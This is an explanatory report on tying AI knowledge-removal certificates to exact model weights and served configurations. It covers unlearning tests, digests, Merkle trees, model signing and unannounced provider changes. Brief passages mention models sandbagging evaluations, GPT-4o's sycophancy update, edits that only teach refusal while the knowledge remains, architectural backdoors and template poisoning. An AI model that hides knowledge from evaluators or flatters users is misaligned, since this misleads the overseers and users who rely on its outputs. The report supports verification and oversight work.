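# Tying a knowledge-removal certificate to the AI models actually served and derived

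## What is a removal certificate, and what must it be tied to?

A removal certificate is a signed statement that a named AI model passed specified tests for the absence of specified knowledge. This is mostly knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. An auditor signs the certificate after examining one saved copy of the model and finding that it fails questions it could once answer. Others, such as a regulator or a company that buys access to the model, can rely on the certificate only if the tests were good and the model they are dealing with is the one the auditor examined. For current AI services, the second condition is often impossible to check.

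### Models and their copies

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists of an architecture, which sets the sequence of calculations, and weights, the billions of learned numbers used in those calculations. Training changes the weights a little at a time, and developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. A model's knowledge is spread across its weights, not stored in separate parts that could be deleted one by one. Two checkpoints can have the same product name but contain different knowledge.

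Developers offer models in two ways. A hosted model stays on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and users send it text and receive text back over the internet without ever getting the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Customers of a hosted model have to trust the provider about which weights produced an answer. People who download open weights can know exactly which file they have, but the developer can't control how they alter it.

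### Unlearning, and why it comes down to tests

Companies train models on text from across the web, and some of that text is hazardous. The thorough remedy is to delete that text and train again, but *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the computing cost of one training run for a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute that edits a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. A model can stop showing knowledge that it still has, which causes problems later.

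The idea began with personal data, where a person asks a company to delete a record and the company wants the record's influence out of the model too. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give the usual formal version. Let A be the training procedure and D_r the data that remain after deletion, so that honest retraining produces A(D_r). Let U be the shortcut that edits the existing model instead. Training involves random choices, so both procedures produce a spread of possible models and not a single one. U counts as an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every set B of possible outcomes,

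P[U's model is in B] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D_r) is in B] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two sides exchanged. With ε and δ both zero, nobody could distinguish editing from retraining even statistically, and the unlearning is exact. Anything looser is approximate.

Earlier writers use "certified unlearning" for a proof that an edited model stays within a given distance of a retrained one. A certificate about dangerous knowledge cannot rely on that proof. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports that most certified methods need a convex loss, which means roughly that the training error forms one valley without separate dips, and large language models do not meet this condition. A more basic problem is that the proof concerns records, and nobody can list the records that make up a dangerous ability. Marino and colleagues point out that a developer could delete the molecular structure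 of a weapon from the data, and the model might still assemble dangerous answers from what is left. The model would then meet the formal definition and still be dangerous. They conclude that formal guarantees for this use are difficult, perhaps impossible, to specify.

That leaves testing, and the standard test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li and colleagues released in 2024 as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model without this knowledge scores about 25 per cent by chance, and researchers look for the score to fall towards that figure after removal.

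### Claim, evidence, identifier

A removal certificate must state which knowledge is absent (the claim), which tests the model passed (the evidence), and which model was tested (the identifier).

A claim that knowledge has been removed is of little use without the evidence, as *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) shows. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, the paper's editing method cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4 per cent. But the model's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test, only fell from 49.32 to 48.01 per cent. The paper's interpretation is that the edit mostly steers the model towards refusing and leaves the facts in place, so someone who had already narrowed a problem to a few options could still use the model to pick the right one. An auditor who relied on the open-ended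 requests would therefore certify "hazardous cybersecurity knowledge removed", while one who relied on WMDP would reject the same claim.

A model can also pass a removal test for the wrong reason. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report for the European Union's data-protection authorities, objects to the membership inference attack, a common check on whether personal data has been deleted. In this attack, an examiner tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training set. A well-built model resists the attack whether or not the record has been deleted. An auditor who tests only for the removed knowledge may also miss damage to other knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that a model can lose harmless knowledge close to the forbidden topic while its score on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, stays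 high.

Unlearning researchers have given the identifier less attention, with one useful exception. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the older, data-record kind of certificate. The proofs concern exact real numbers, but a company ships rounded ones, so the paper's system checks the actual file about to be released. Any repair, recomputation or re-encoding that changes the file produces a new artifact, which needs a new certificate.

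The exact file matters because even the number format can determine whether a model meets the required tolerance. In one of their experiments, no BF16 file could meet it, but an FP16 file could, although both formats use 16 bits per number. The operator runs their check on its own release, so it does not convince a suspicious outsider, and they acknowledge that closeness to a retrained model does not establish "semantic forgetting". But the rule that a certificate belongs to one exact file applies directly here.

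### Does anyone issue such certificates?

As of December 2026, no regulator or standards body appears to issue removal certificates. Companies can get certificates for how they manage AI. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and others now advertise certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and responds to problems. Private firms, not ISO, carry out the audits, and a company can hold the certificate regardless of what knowledge its models contain. The first European standard written to support the EU's AI Act, from July 2026, likewise concerns how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls.

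Recent American laws come a little closer. Illinois passed an act in July 2026 that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the auditor's job as checking the developer's compliance with the act. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) called the act the only AI law in the country with a third-party audit requirement. California followed in September with a voluntary scheme. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Such an organisation could choose to test for removed knowledge, but the statute doesn't require it to, and no developer has to hire one. The agency must also publish a notice that its criteria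 do not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system or model.

The removal certificate is a proposal, though most of its parts exist. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how they could fit together. The developer loads a model, and the auditor loads test code and test data, into a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can sign a report of what it runs. The environment runs the test and signs a record that ties short digests of the model, the code and the data to the score. The record goes into a public log. When a user later sends a question to the model inside such an environment, the answer carries a second signed record that links it to the audited model and its score. The prototype ran ordinary benchmarks for general knowledge, summarisation and toxic output on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers did not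 try to certify a removal, but the design would accept WMDP like any other test.

### Bound and unbound claims

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) provides terms for identifying what a certificate covers. In ordinary software, a security warning lists the affected versions, and anyone can check whether they run one of them. The name of a hosted AI model instead refers to a service that the provider puts together at the moment of the request. The paper uses "configuration" to mean everything that may materially affect the behaviour under test: weights, hidden instructions, search tools, filters, sampling settings, software, hardware, and the routing that decides which machine answers.

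They define a resolution as a mapping r from identifiers to configurations, written r: I → S ∪ {⊥}, where ⊥ means that the identifier leads to no configuration. An identifier i is stable over a context C, written stable(r, i, C), if it leads to the same configuration at every observation within C. The context may be a stretch of time, a country, a population of users, or some combination. A claim about the system called i, for use in C, is bound if stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) ≠ ⊥, and unbound otherwise. The second condition is needed because an identifier that never leads to a configuration would otherwise count as stable.

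To say "this system has property P" is to claim both that somebody tested a configuration and found P, and that people who request the system by name now get that same configuration. The first claim can be true even when the second is false or unknowable.

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o model had become oddly agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and rolled the change back within four days. The model was labeled "GPT-4o" throughout. Suppose a researcher had accurately measured how often the model corrected users' mistakes the week before the update. A colleague who repeated the test after the update and got a lower figure could not have told whether the first result was wrong, the two methods differed, or the model had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations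 of the model's persona and reasoning, which is slightly too strong by their own definitions. The researcher's finding would have remained true of the configuration tested, but it would no longer have been useful, because nobody outside OpenAI could return to that configuration or know whether the rollback had restored it exactly.

A removal certificate, like the researcher's figure, depends on a stable model identifier. With one, a regulator can check whether the system now in service is the certified one. If it is, the certificate stands; if not, the auditor must test again. If the identifier is unstable, the regulator cannot check this, and must either order fresh audits on a timetable, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every conversation as possibly one with an uncertified model. More specific names do not solve this by themselves, since Ristea and Mavroudis also found that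 OpenAI's own backend identifiers shifted constantly under dated, supposedly fixed model names.

The definitions do not specify which differences between configurations are material. Stability requires "the same configuration", while instability means two or more "materially different" ones. A new set of weights is a material difference and a new graphics card probably is not, but a change of number format is harder to classify when the claim is about removed knowledge.

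### The chain from audit to user

A certificate has to hold along a chain of four links:

audited checkpoint → released or deployed file → served answer → derivative

The order is a simplification, because a derivative (a model made from another model) usually starts from the file. Only distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, can be done without the file.

The finding may be false even for the audited checkpoint, and identifying that checkpoint exactly does not prevent this. The tests may miss knowledge the model still has, as with the model that refused open questions but passed the multiple-choice ones. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. This is a particular problem for knowledge tests, because a model that conceals what it knows gets the same score as one that knows nothing.

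The model may change between the checkpoint and the file. Auditors often get access before release, and the developer may then keep training the model, convert the weights to another format, or deploy the wrong version. Zhao and colleagues would require a new certificate after any such change to the file.

The served answer depends on more than the model file. A provider may update the service without notice or show different versions to different users. A company that re-hosts an open-weight model may run a compressed copy to save money without disclosing it. Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a harsher assumption, that the provider tunes a changed system to give the old answers to the questions a checker is likely to ask. A filter can make a service appear to lack knowledge that the weights still hold. Marino and colleagues do not count filtering as unlearning, because they reserve the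 term for changes to the model's parameters to keep it from growing too broad. A search tool can fetch the missing facts from a web page even when the weights no longer hold them.

A derivative is openly a different file from the original, and it may not have kept the removal. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to four bits per weight, a routine step for running it on cheap hardware, and warns policymakers who rely on unlearning for safety certification. Further training can also bring back removed knowledge. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its own method slows this recovery but does not prevent it.

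Schnabl and colleagues can produce a signed record that a given compressed model came from a given original, and they propose treating an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the original. That may be fair for general benchmarks, but it is risky for removed knowledge because compression can undo the removal. Proof that one model came from the other does not show that a test result for one holds for both.

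## How can a certificate name one exact set of weights?

An auditor can identify a checkpoint exactly by computing a digest from its bytes and writing that digest into the certificate. Anyone with a copy can later recompute the digest and check that it matches. Software distributors have identified files this way for decades. The method is harder to apply to language models because a model usually spans several files, the same weights can be stored in differently arranged files, and the weights alone do not determine what a user gets.

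### From a file to a digest

SHA-256, the hash function behind most of the tools in this section, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. It pads the file to a multiple of 64 bytes and starts from a fixed 256-bit value. It then mixes each 64-byte block in turn into that value through 64 rounds of additions, shifts and logical operations. The value left after the last block is the digest. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a 100-gigabyte file also produces a very different digest.

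There are far more possible files than digests, so some files must share one. NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the American federal standard for these functions, calls a hash function secure if nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or find two different files with the same digest. Cryptographers call the second property collision resistance, and a removal certificate depends on it because the developer may be the one cheating. A developer who could build two models with the same digest could send the harmless one to the auditor and release the other, and the certificate would match both. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts.

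A certificate should name the hash function as well as the digest, because older functions can become insecure and need replacing. NIST, for example, plans to finish phasing out SHA-1 by the end of 2030. A developer can publish the digest of secret weights without revealing the weights, although cryptographers have stricter commitment schemes for cases where the published value must reveal nothing about them.

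### Many files, one digest

A certificate for a model in several files could list a digest for each. It could also combine them into one with a Merkle tree, which hashes digests together in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. Take a model in four files, F₁ to F₄, and write H for SHA-256 and ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

h₁ = H(F₁), h₂ = H(F₂), h₃ = H(F₃), h₄ = H(F₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

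root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The certificate needs only the root. Someone who has downloaded only F₃ can check that file if given two more digests, h₄ and h₁₂. They hash F₃ to get h₃, join h₃ with h₄ and hash the result to get h₃₄, then join h₁₂ with h₃₄, hash again, and compare the result with the root. Doubling the number of files adds one digest to this check, so checking one file from a model split into 1,024 files takes ten digests.

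If an attacker alters one weight in F₃, h₃, h₃₄ and the root change, while h₁, h₂, h₄ and h₁₂ stay the same. Comparing the original and altered trees from the top down therefore leads to the altered file. The formulas above omit a standard precaution that Ali and Cassioli (2026) describe in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*. Their system prefixes each string with a label such as "leaf:" or "node:" before hashing it, so that nobody can pass off a pair of joined digests as a file.

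### Hashing files or hashing tensors

A file's digest covers every byte, including bytes that play no part in the model's calculations. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, encountered this problem when they converted a published model from one file format to another. One version of the conversion program reproduced the published result exactly. A newer version reproduced all the weights but wrote different metadata (the descriptive notes at the head of the file), so the two files have different digests even though they contain the same model.

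Ali and Cassioli avoid the problem by hashing tensors, the named blocks of numbers that make up the weights. They work with safetensors, a common format whose header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. For example, given a 256-byte tensor called attn.weight, with 8 × 8 numbers of four bytes each, the system hashes those bytes, puts the text "tensor:attn.weight:F32:[8,8]:" in front of the result, and hashes again. It sorts the tensors by name and builds a Merkle tree over them. The calculation doesn't use a tensor's position in the file, so if an auditor built one such tree over all of a model's files, the root would stay the same however the developer distributed the tensors among them.

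| Change | Digest of the files | Digest of the tensors | What the model computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tensors in fewer, larger files | new | same | the same |
| New note in a file's header | new | same | the same |
| Same tensors in another file format | new | same, if names and encoding match | the same |
| One altered weight | new | new | something slightly different |
| 32-bit numbers rounded to 16 bits | new | new | something slightly different |
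| New chat template in a file's header | new | same | the same, but from differently wrapped messages |

Ali and Cassioli tested the scheme only on models smaller than two megabytes. They ran eight trials at each of three sizes, changing one random byte each time. The scheme identified the right tensor in every trial, as its design guarantees, while an ordinary tree over one-megabyte chunks of the largest model could only narrow the change to about 40 of its 80 tensors. Ali and Cassioli acknowledge that a signed list of tensor digests would locate a single change just as well. The person checking also needs an authentic copy of the model to identify the altered tensor, because the root alone shows only that something changed. Speed need not be an obstacle for larger models, since *Sentry* (2025) computes a digest for each layer, and one for the whole model, on the graphics processor.

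Hashing tensors only works if everyone turns the same numbers into the same bytes. *H-CRSPV* (2026) lists what this canonical encoding must specify, including the width of each number, the order of its bytes and the order in which the program reads a tensor's coordinates. The program must also reject a file in which two entries share an identifier, since different software might pick different entries. The paper warns that exact binding "moves security weight onto decoding and canonicalization". A bug in the program that reads the tensors could give two different models the same root, whereas a program that hashes a plain file doesn't have to interpret its contents.

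Even a careful encoding can be too strict. Liu and Tsai compressed each of two models on different kinds of processor and found one tensor in each model whose bytes differed even though it represented the same numbers. The processors had encoded all-zero blocks differently.

A certificate could reasonably include both file digests and a tensor root. Users can use the file digests to check whether they have the audited release. Someone who has only repackaged that release can use the tensor root to show that the weights are unchanged, without hiring the auditor again.

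### What else the manifest must list

A manifest is a list of a release's parts with a digest for each. One that lists only the weights leaves out several things that affect the answers:

- Architecture settings give the number of layers, the way the model tracks word order and other constants. The same tensors produce different results under different settings.
- The tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces. With another tokenizer, the model receives different numbers for the same question.
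- The chat template wraps a user's message in the markers the model learned in training, and it can add instructions the user never sees.
- Adapters are small sets of extra weights that the software adds to the main ones at loading time. An adapter could restore removed knowledge while every file of the original model keeps its digest.
- The number format, and for a compressed model the whole recipe for compressing it, determines which rounded weights the model uses.

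Some releases also include their own program code. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that publishers declare this code. When Google (2025) announced a software library for signing models, it warned that attackers can build backdoors into a model's architecture that are triggered only by certain inputs.

Attackers have reason to look for the parts a manifest leaves out. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and auxiliary files, which publishers often change after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack. The paper reports that this practice is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as interface code that anyone may edit.

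Adapters create a different problem, because many variants may share one base model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) considers a deployment with regional and language-specific versions, and uses a Merkle tree so that the shared base needs checking only once. A removal certificate can use the same kind of tree, but the auditor would still have to test each combination of base and adapter, because a matching base shows only that the base is the audited one.

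A manifest for a compressed model may need enough detail for someone else to repeat the compression. Many people run open models on their own computers from GGUF files, which store quantized weights. Usually someone other than the developer makes these files, so the developer's signature covers the original weights but not the GGUF file. The quantizer can sign the GGUF file, but that only shows who made it. To confirm that the file was made from the original weights with no other changes, someone has to repeat the compression and get the same bytes.

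Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model hub Hugging Face, 198 of which contained a suitable file. None recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the compression software, and the GGUF format has no field for it. Nineteen named the software release in their descriptions. Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of the repositories, but the published descriptions were enough to recreate only one. After they supplied a compiler setting and the number format of each tensor, seven of the eight were identical on ordinary PC processors.

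Those attempts used the publisher's own calibration file, which records how much each weight matters and guides the rounding. When Liu and Tsai recomputed that file for one model from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A manifest therefore has to include the calibration file's digest, and the publisher has to supply the file. Testing the compressed file and naming it directly in the certificate is simpler, and it avoids assuming that the removal survived the rounding.

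### Names can move

A repository's owner can make a name such as "company/model", or a tag such as "latest" or "v2", refer to new files without changing the name or tag. A content digest always refers to the same content, because new content has a new digest.

Someone other than the owner can also change which weights a name refers to. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, cite a case in which researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts. Anyone holding a token with the right permissions could have uploaded files under the account holder's name.

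When operators load a model by name, the name may also come to point to different weights between the security check and the download. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes this problem in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on clusters of servers, where the cluster applies its security policy before the weights are downloaded from online storage. Kliukovkin proposes that the operator write the expected digest into the deployment settings and that the system not start if the downloaded bytes do not match. For a 140-gigabyte model, computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the time, while computing it afterwards added 53 per cent. KServe's community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

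### Who signs, and how

A digest on a web page is only as trustworthy as the page, since an attacker who can replace the model can probably replace the digest beside it. A digital signature removes this weakness. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on the digest, and anyone can check that signature with the public key.

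*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, and a provenance claim describes how someone made the model and from what. A property claim has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", where P could be a benchmark score. A removal certificate is a property claim. The developer would sign the manifest, and the auditor would sign a separate statement containing the manifest's root digest, the tests and the scores.

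The usual format for such a statement is in-toto, an open standard from ordinary software. An in-toto statement has one or more subjects, each with a digest, and a predicate containing the claim. Tan and colleagues propose recording claims about a model's training this way and tying them to the digest, so that nobody can transfer a claim to another model with a similar filename. Their position paper includes an evaluation plan but no results yet.

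The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in June 2025, applies the format to models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that an OMS signature covers a list of all the files and their hashes. The signature sits in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Signers can use ordinary keys, company certificates or Sigstore. At its release, the specification had only a placeholder for custom fields, so an auditor would have needed a separate statement to record test results.

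Sigstore is a free service that spares signers from guarding a private key for years. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The signer's computer makes a pair of keys for this one use.
2. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the public key to that account. It is typically valid for about ten minutes.
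3. The computer signs the model's digest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log.
4. Rekor adds an entry and returns a Merkle proof that the entry is in the log, the same kind of proof as the check on F₃ above. The signer no longer needs the private key.

Rekor is a transparency log, a public record that its operator can add entries to but nobody can quietly delete them from. A thief with a stolen account can still sign a model, but a developer who watches the log can notice the false signature, and users can confirm that they have the same version as everyone else. If removal certificates were logged this way, regulators could also see every certificate an auditor had issued.

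Signing adds little time to the hashing. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 32 minutes to hash the repository of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tried at 2,276 gigabytes, and 0.6 seconds to sign it. The repository of the 8-billion-parameter version took one second to hash. They hashed large files in one-gigabyte chunks and then hashed the list of results, which gives a different digest from hashing the whole file at once. This is another reason a manifest has to state the hashing method.

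CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. It advises users to check the signature just before loading the model, and anyone who fine-tunes, distils or quantizes the model to sign the result as a new one. The guidance describes three levels of signing. The first ties a file to its maker, the second links a model's signature to those of the models and data it came from, and the third, which a removal certificate would need, adds structured claims that an organisation's software can check against the organisation's rules.

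### How many models have signatures?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, which calls NGC the first major model hub to do so. OpenSSF describes a system at Google in which the model hub checks signatures itself and shows users a "signed" status. But most open models are on Hugging Face, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite measurements from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2 per cent of its models used the hub's own signing feature.

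There seems to be no more recent count for Hugging Face, and the indirect evidence from 2026 is discouraging. Kliukovkin found that some publishers now sign, but operators still have to set up the checks by hand. Even if a removal certificate issued today named the right digest, most of the people who run the model could fail to check it.

### What a matching digest leaves open

A model can have a valid signature and still be the wrong version. Suppose a developer signs a model, removes some dangerous knowledge from it, and signs the new version too. Both signatures remain valid. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older signed version, and a system that checks only who signed will accept it. Here the older version still has the dangerous knowledge, so the operator has to compare the model with the digest in the certificate.

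A digest also doesn't show whether a model is safe, since it identifies a dangerous model as precisely as a harmless one. Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor. Repeating the compression cannot reveal that the original weights were malicious, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge, because a malicious model that was compressed correctly still reproduces exactly.

Users of a hosted model have no file to hash, so a provider can publish the certified digest and run different weights. Even an honest operator who checks the file at startup learns only what was on the disk at that moment, and Kliukovkin notes that another program with access to the same storage could change it afterwards. Sharif proposes, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that providers sign each answer along with details of the model that produced it. That would make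 a provider accountable for a false statement, but the provider holds the signing key and could attach the certified model's details to an answer from a different model. Ruling that out requires evidence the provider doesn't control, such as a measurement by the hardware that loads the weights.

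## Why does a model's name not settle which model is served?

Customers identify a hosted model by the name they put in their request, such as "gpt-4o". The provider decides which model runs under that name. A removal certificate for "gpt-4o" would therefore cover whatever OpenAI chose to run under that name, including versions no auditor had tested.

### From the name to the answer

Software reaches a hosted model through an API, a channel for sending requests to the provider's computers. Each request contains the user's text and a model name, which the provider's system first looks up. Some names are aliases, which the provider points to newer versions as it releases them. Others are snapshots, which should lead to the same version for as long as the provider offers it. Many snapshot names include a date.

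Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot with fixed weights, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names between the two releases. DeepSeek has put new versions under old names. When it launched the full release of V4-Pro in August 2026, DeepSeek (2026) told API customers that the model names would stay the same. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Pro API Update Adds Responses API Support* (2026) reported that the name deepseek-v4-pro now referred to DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813.

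After the lookup, a router sends the request to one of many machines, which may differ in hardware, software and location. For Claude models since Sonnet 4.5, Amazon's and Google's clouds offer regional addresses, which keep a request in one part of the world, and global ones, which send it wherever there is capacity. Anthropic says models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform. During a staged rollout, however, a provider gives a new version to some users before others, so two people can use the same name at the same time and reach different models.

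The provider also adds hidden instructions to the user's text, runs filters over the request and sometimes the answer, and applies sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. Anthropic promises in its documentation never to update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing name, but says that the router, safety filters and sampling logic can change. It must therefore be using "configuration" more narrowly than Ristea and Mavroudis, who include all of those parts. The promise is still useful for a removal certificate, because knowledge that is absent from fixed weights stays absent. But an auditor who tests the service from outside is also testing the filters, which can change the next day.

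### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

OpenAI has offered a more specific identifier than the model's name. Its older API returns a short code, system_fingerprint, with each answer. OpenAI says the code identifies the configuration that handled the request, and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed. If the value stayed constant for a dated snapshot, an auditor could write it into a certificate.

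Ristea and Mavroudis tested this between March 11 and May 10, 2026, by sending the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 requests. They fixed the random seed and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, to zero. Every request came from one American account at one internet address. The fingerprint can depend on settings the user chooses, so they kept those constant to ensure that any variation had to come from OpenAI's side. They collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each name.

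| Name in the request | Kind of name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | snapshot | 37 | 18.8 per cent |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | snapshot | 77 | 14.8 per cent |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | snapshot | 129 | 10.2 per cent |
| gpt-4o | alias | 137 | 10.4 per cent |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | snapshot | 163 | 8.4 per cent |
| gpt-4.1 | alias | 223 | 7.2 per cent |

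A certificate listing the most common fingerprint would have matched fewer than one request in five, even for the steadiest name. Dated names did only a little better than the aliases pointing to them.

The study doesn't show that OpenAI changed any weights. The company hasn't published exactly what the code depends on, and a new value could come from a software update or a different type of machine. Those causes seem likelier to explain most of the variation, since it is hard to see why a company would run 223 different sets of weights under one name in two months.

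The codes seem to carry some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot, the one OpenAI's documentation says it pointed to, and none with the other two gpt-4o snapshots. But an outsider who sees a new value can't tell whether the model or the system around it has changed. An unchanged value is only weak evidence that the model is the same, because OpenAI sets the value itself. The company now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

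### Changes that customers were not told about

The overly agreeable version of GPT-4o released in April 2025 had new weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In less than a week, a regular user of "GPT-4o" could have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again.

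OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the launch in May 2024, and that every such update involves new training. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

Some changes go unannounced because the provider doesn't know about them. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report, describes a bug that worsened a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4, 2025. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5, and the company later found that it had also affected Opus 3. According to InfoQ (2025), Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in its infrastructure. One was a routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The symptoms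 differed by platform, which made the reports confusing. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load.

These bugs are a problem for any scheme in which the provider vouches for its own service. If Anthropic had signed each answer that August as coming from a certified configuration, it would have signed some false statements in good faith.

The product around a model can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three such changes in the spring of 2026, which affected Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products:

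- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and told users so in the product.
- From March 26 a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
- On April 16 a new hidden instruction limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words. One later evaluation put the cost at 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

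The company had reversed all three changes by April 20. They never affected the API, so an auditor testing Opus 4.6 through the API and a programmer using it in Claude Code would have been served different configurations under the same name.

### Changes that providers announced

In September 2026 DeepSeek announced a plan to answer requests for one model with another. DeepSeek (2026) said that from September 14 all requests for deepseek-v4-pro would go to V4.1-Flash, a newer and cheaper model with a different architecture, until V4.1-Pro was ready. ifeng's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) reports that the company first announced the redirect on September 9 and postponed it the next day. Yicai's *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026) reports that on September 11 DeepSeek gave in to users and said V4 Pro would stay available at the same price.

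DeepSeek did retire the older V4-Flash, and it temporarily sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1-Flash so that existing programs would keep working. Developers who read the notice knew about the change, but the people using their apps may not have.

Another host, the cloud platform CloudBase, chose a different replacement. It told users of DeepSeek's V4-Flash to change the model name in their code by September 27, and said it would automatically move anyone who hadn't to a version labelled 0731. Two customers who kept requesting the same retired model could therefore get different substitutes, depending on the host. Hosts can also lag behind a developer's safety updates. When Anthropic updated a biology filter on August 6, 2026, its own platforms got the new version first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

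Even an update that the developer calls minor can alter what a model knows. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with vLLM's software, lists a set of weights from October 17, 2026 that has the same architecture, settings, tokenizer and prompt format as the original September release. DeepSeek reports that the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, rose from 36.8 to 42.6 without tools. The commands for running the two versions differ only in the name of the weights. A host could easily swap one version for the other behind a public name, and an audit of the September weights would not be reliable evidence about the October ones.

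### When another model answers the dangerous questions

Anthropic openly sends some sensitive requests to a different model, and the topics overlap heavily with those of a removal certificate. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that filters check every request to its Fable models, including any files and search results the model reads. When a filter flags a biology or chemistry request, Opus 5 answers instead, as it does for some requests about building advanced AI systems. Requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Anthropic says it switches models for biology because Opus 5 is less capable in the field and so less useful to someone with bad intentions.

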